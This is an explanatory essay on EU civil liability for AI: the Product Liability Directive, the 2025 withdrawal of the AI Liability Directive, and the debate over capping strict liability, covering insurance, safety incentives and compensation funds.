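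Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough on their own. The job candidate in Wendehorst's example, rejected by recruitment software, would therefore get nothing from the software's producer under the directive, although the Parliament's text might have made the software's operator pay.

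Producers also have defences, the most important for AI being that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. An AI company might argue this about behaviour that no test had revealed. But the defence now depends on what could be discovered throughout the period in which the producer controls the product, including through updates, so a company that learns of a flaw after the sale cannot rely on its earlier ignorance. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm this causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this with the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg had abolished the defence for all products, and France, Hungary and Spain had abolished it for some.

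Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. Their claims expire ten years after the product reached the market. If an injury was slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years, up from the 15 the Commission had proposed.

A producer can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, and the directive does not make insurance compulsory. If a start-up owes €100 million and has €5 million in assets and insurance, its victims can recover at most €5 million, which is less than any cap the old directive allowed. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but don't have to.

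### The company that only uses the system

The parcel company is not liable under the directive if it only buys the robot and sends it out. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the robot for its own use, put its name on it as the maker, or substantially modified it and put it back into service. The European Commission noted in its impact assessment for the AI Liability Directive that product liability does not cover claims based on the wrongful use of a product. If the robot works as designed but the company sends it onto a crowded pavement it was never meant for, the pedestrian will usually have to rely on national law.

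National law may still contain caps, because Article 15 forbids limits only on liability under the directive, and Article 2 leaves claims on other grounds untouched. The German limit of €10 million for deaths and injuries in automated driving therefore still applies. Someone injured by a self-driving car in Germany can claim up to that limit from the car's keeper without proving a defect. If they can prove a defect, they can claim from the manufacturer without any limit.

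## The 2025 withdrawal and the dispute over capping strict liability

The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which also ended the promised review of strict liability for operators. Politicians have since argued mainly about whether the EU needs special liability rules for AI. They rarely discuss caps, although any new plan for strict liability would have to address them.

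### How the talks stalled

The Parliament and the Council set the proposal aside until they had agreed on the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission sent them an updated text that followed the Act's final wording. By then the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, was almost law, and many people doubted that the EU needed a second set of rules. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest among governments.

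MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* cites a press report that France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections to the proposed directive at a Council meeting in November 2024. Objections there ranged from a complaint that the text was too complex for victims to a demand that the Commission withdraw it.

Axel Voss was again the Parliament's rapporteur. He planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and expected the full Parliament to vote in February 2026. He thought the new product liability rules left enough gaps to justify the directive, but he told a committee debate that "we will consider dropping it" if it created no added value for businesses, consumers or member states, as Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

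### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive in its annual work programme among the proposals it intended to withdraw. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider a new proposal or a different approach, but set no deadline.

The Parliament and the Council had six months to object. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). That is why some accounts date the withdrawal to February and others to October.

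Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the work programme, had "serious doubt it would make progress this year". His doubt was reasonable, since the full Parliament would not have voted in 2025 on Voss's timetable, but it was also a reason to wait a year. The opposition in the Council is better evidence that the proposal was in trouble.

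Another reason, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was that member states would have ended up having to "apply the rules in different ways" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This was true, but the Commission itself had chosen minimum harmonisation in 2022, and it could have proposed stricter harmonisation instead of withdrawing the proposal.

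Some people suspected that American pressure led to the withdrawal, because the Commission announced it during the week of an AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation and met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, asked for the Commission's documents on the withdrawal and went to court when he did not get them. The timing alone proves little, since several governments had opposed the directive months earlier.

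Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and predicted "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". But in May 2025 the Parliament's Internal Market Committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked Voss's committee to propose rejecting it. Technology companies argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered the problem, while consumer groups wanted the additional rules. Hayes reported for HR Policy Global that industry groups called the withdrawal a "positive and welcome development".

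The withdrawal also removed the Commission's obligation to review strict liability again. If the EU had adopted the directive in 2026, the review would not have been due until about 2033, but now there is no deadline.

### What each side wants

Opponents of an AI-specific law would leave strict liability and any caps on it to each country. Where product liability does not apply, victims would have to rely on national law, which may cap damages, as Germany's does for automated driving.

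In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Andrea Bertolini (2025) warns that national rules will diverge and become harder to replace. Companies that work across borders would have to learn all of them, so a decision not to regulate at EU level could leave businesses with more regulation overall.

Supporters of making claims easier to prove wanted to keep something like the Commission's directive. By 2025 they included Voss, although he had drafted the Parliament's plan for capped strict liability five years earlier. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), also saw the directive as a useful step for victims, despite its vague wording. Frattone doubted that it was fair to hold every user of a high-risk system strictly liable, including people with no expertise, but did not discuss caps. A cap could protect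 such users, and so could making only professional operators strictly liable, as the Commission's option 2 would have done.

Bertolini considered the Commission's text worse than no directive. Courts would have had to fit its presumptions into 27 systems of fault-based liability, and Bertolini expected many courts to rely on more familiar national rules instead. The directive would also have made it harder to pass a better EU law.

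The third group wants strict liability for some systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, proposed it in its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) for high-risk systems under the AI Act and for general-purpose AI, which people can adapt to many tasks. The institute argued that judges know less than developers about how much care is enough. It gave the example of a healthcare chatbot that encourages a patient to harm herself. A court might be unable to tell whether the developer had been negligent, but under strict liability it would not need to decide that.

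The Future of Life Institute also wanted the law to let victims claim for immaterial harm and to cover harm to society, such as election interference. It recommended the Parliament's 2020 resolution as a model for dividing liability among operators and for insurance, but did not mention its caps. The omission is significant because a developer that had to pay for the effects of a manipulated election could owe almost unlimited damages.

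In the Parliament's September 2024 study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2024) discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. He criticised the Commission for comparing the options incompletely and giving only an abridged analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, one of the options he highlighted was strict liability combined with caps. His criticism is fair, since the Commission's option 2 had no EU cap and its staff never scored a version with one.

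Hacker saw benefits in strict liability: simpler compensation, better enforcement, and companies paying for the harm they cause. But it might also discourage small firms, encourage vexatious claims, especially over immaterial harm, and keep useful AI off the market. MediaLaws objected that the study did not explain how to balance these effects. A cap might reassure a small firm that feared one ruinous claim, but it would do much less to deter vexatious claims because it does not limit how many people can sue.

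Bertolini wanted strict liability for all high-risk systems, with force majeure as the main defence. The victim would claim from one company, either the one that supplied the system under its own name or the one that used it professionally. That company could then recover money from whoever caused the fault. Of these authors, only Bertolini rejected caps outright, arguing that a cap of two million euros might be far too high for a smart-home device and "absolutely inadequate" for a driverless car crash with several victims.

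Only the second half of that argument counts against a cap. If a smart-home device never causes €2 million of damage, the cap never applies and does no harm. The crash is a good reason to reject one low cap for everything, but lawmakers could set different caps for cars, medical devices and household robots. Bertolini considers rules for separate types of AI clearer than general ones. A second objection applies even to separate caps. If EU law limits compensation, victims will sue under national laws that allow more, and the uniform rule will lose much of its purpose.

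| Position | Strict liability | Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2020 | High-risk systems | €2 million and €1 million |
| Commission, 2022 | Review later | Amounts left to national law |
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | High-risk and general-purpose AI | Not mentioned |
| Hacker, 2024 | Mixed with fault-based liability | An option the Commission should have examined |
| Internal Market Committee, 2025 | No AI liability directive | Left to national law |
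| Frattone on Verfassungsblog, 2025 | Doubtful for all users | Not mentioned |
| Bertolini, 2025 | High-risk systems | Against |

The subject returned in October 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, linked the new interest to incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before the systems were on sale. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the Parliament, argued for a new European approach. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that other members called for the Commission to revive the directive and that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

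Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties that support von der Leyen are divided. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But the owner of an exploding charger can already claim under product liability law, and so can someone injured by defective AI. The harder cases are those without a defect. Reviving the 2022 text would help victims in those cases only if they could show fault, and it would leave the question of caps unresolved.

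### Can insurers cover unlimited liability?

Insurers do not need a legal cap to limit their own risk, since they can set a maximum in the policy. Some even accept unlimited risks; French motor insurers, for example, must cover injuries to other people without any maximum.

AI is harder to insure than driving. Insurers have decades of data on motor accidents, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. They have little data on AI, and a fault in one popular model could harm the customers of thousands of companies at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not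 an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

The Parliament's cap would not have solved that problem. It applied to each operation of a system, so 10,000 accidents at the full €2 million would still have cost insurers €20 billion. A limit on all the claims from one fault, like the old €70 million option for producers, would have protected insurers much better, but it would have left 10,000 victims with an average of only €7,000 each.

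Insurers accept some AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty chatbots. Such policies have limits, so they do not show that insurers will take on all AI liability.

Bertolini argues that strict liability would itself make insurance easier, because companies would know in advance when they had to pay. Making one company liable would also be cheaper than having several insure against the same accident. Nuclear law already does this by making the operator of the power station liable, so its suppliers do not need their own cover for a nuclear accident. But knowing who will pay does not help an insurer estimate how large the biggest claim will be.

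A cap is more useful if insurance is compulsory, since an operator that can't buy the required cover has to shut down. But the law can require a fixed amount of insurance without limiting liability to that amount. Germany required nuclear operators to have €2.5 billion in insurance or other financial security, while their liability was unlimited. A similar rule for AI could require as much cover as insurers were willing to sell.

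### Would a cap make operators less careful?

Suppose a company runs a driverless bus that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing €50 million. A better braking system would halve that chance and cost €20,000 a year. It would prevent €25,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying.

If liability is unlimited and the company has enough money to pay, buying the brakes saves it €25,000 in expected compensation, so it buys them. With a €2 million cap, the brakes save it only €1,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them. It also gains nothing from a measure that would reduce the damage from €50 million to €10 million, because it would pay €2 million either way.

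Unlimited liability does not fully solve this for small companies. If the bus company has only €5 million and no insurance, the brakes save it about €2,500 a year, so it still won't buy them. This is the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A cap therefore weakens the incentive most for large companies that could have paid. Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive for small ones, but only if the insurer inspects the bus and charges less for better brakes.

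A cap's effect on safety depends on whether liability makes companies more careful. The Future of Life Institute thinks strict liability would encourage developers to make AI safer, in which case a low cap could weaken that incentive. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had increased spending on safety, and thinks that safety regulation and a company's reputation matter more. On that view, a cap does little harm to safety, and the main objection to it is that victims lose money.

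Experience with nuclear power does not settle whether capping liability reduces safety. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators pay for an accident. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the limit was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the figure to about $2.3 million. Both estimates depend on assumptions about very rare disasters, and they measure the costs the limit shifts away from operators, not whether it makes reactors less safe.

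The American limit is also far higher than the Parliament's. Each nuclear site has $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the operators of all the reactors contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. This shared coverage would be easier to set up for the few companies that build the largest AI models than for thousands of small companies running delivery robots.

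### Who pays for the rest?

Suppose the bus crashes and the passengers lose €20 million between them. The company has €6 million of its own. The table compares the Parliament's cap with unlimited strict liability, leaving aside legal costs and any other claims.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Company pays | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million cap, insured up to the cap | €2 million | €0 | €18 million |
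| No cap and no insurance | €0 | €6 million | €14 million |
| No cap, with €5 million of compulsory insurance | €5 million | €6 million | €9 million |

The €5 million of insurance matches the EU's 2009 minimum for motor insurance. With that insurance and no cap, the passengers receive €11 million instead of €2 million. This may bankrupt the company, which is a real harm, especially if it took every reasonable precaution. But under the cap, the company keeps its €6 million while injured people go without care.

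A compensation fund could pay the rest under any of these rules. EU countries must already have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured drivers, and motor insurers commonly pay for it. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from operators with compulsory insurance. Lawmakers would have to decide whether safer operators should pay less, since a uniform levy would make careful companies subsidise careless ones.

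The fund would need €18 million for this accident with a €2 million cap, compared with €9 million under unlimited liability and compulsory insurance. The cap would therefore move €9 million of the cost from one company and its insurer to all the companies that paid into the fund, or to taxpayers if the government financed it.

In a large enough disaster, taxpayers may have to help pay compensation even without a cap. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear power station liable without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of financial security. Compensation for the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion. The government provided the money to keep the company solvent, and the company and other nuclear operators are repaying it over many years. The company could not pay at once, but unlimited liability kept it responsible for the debt.
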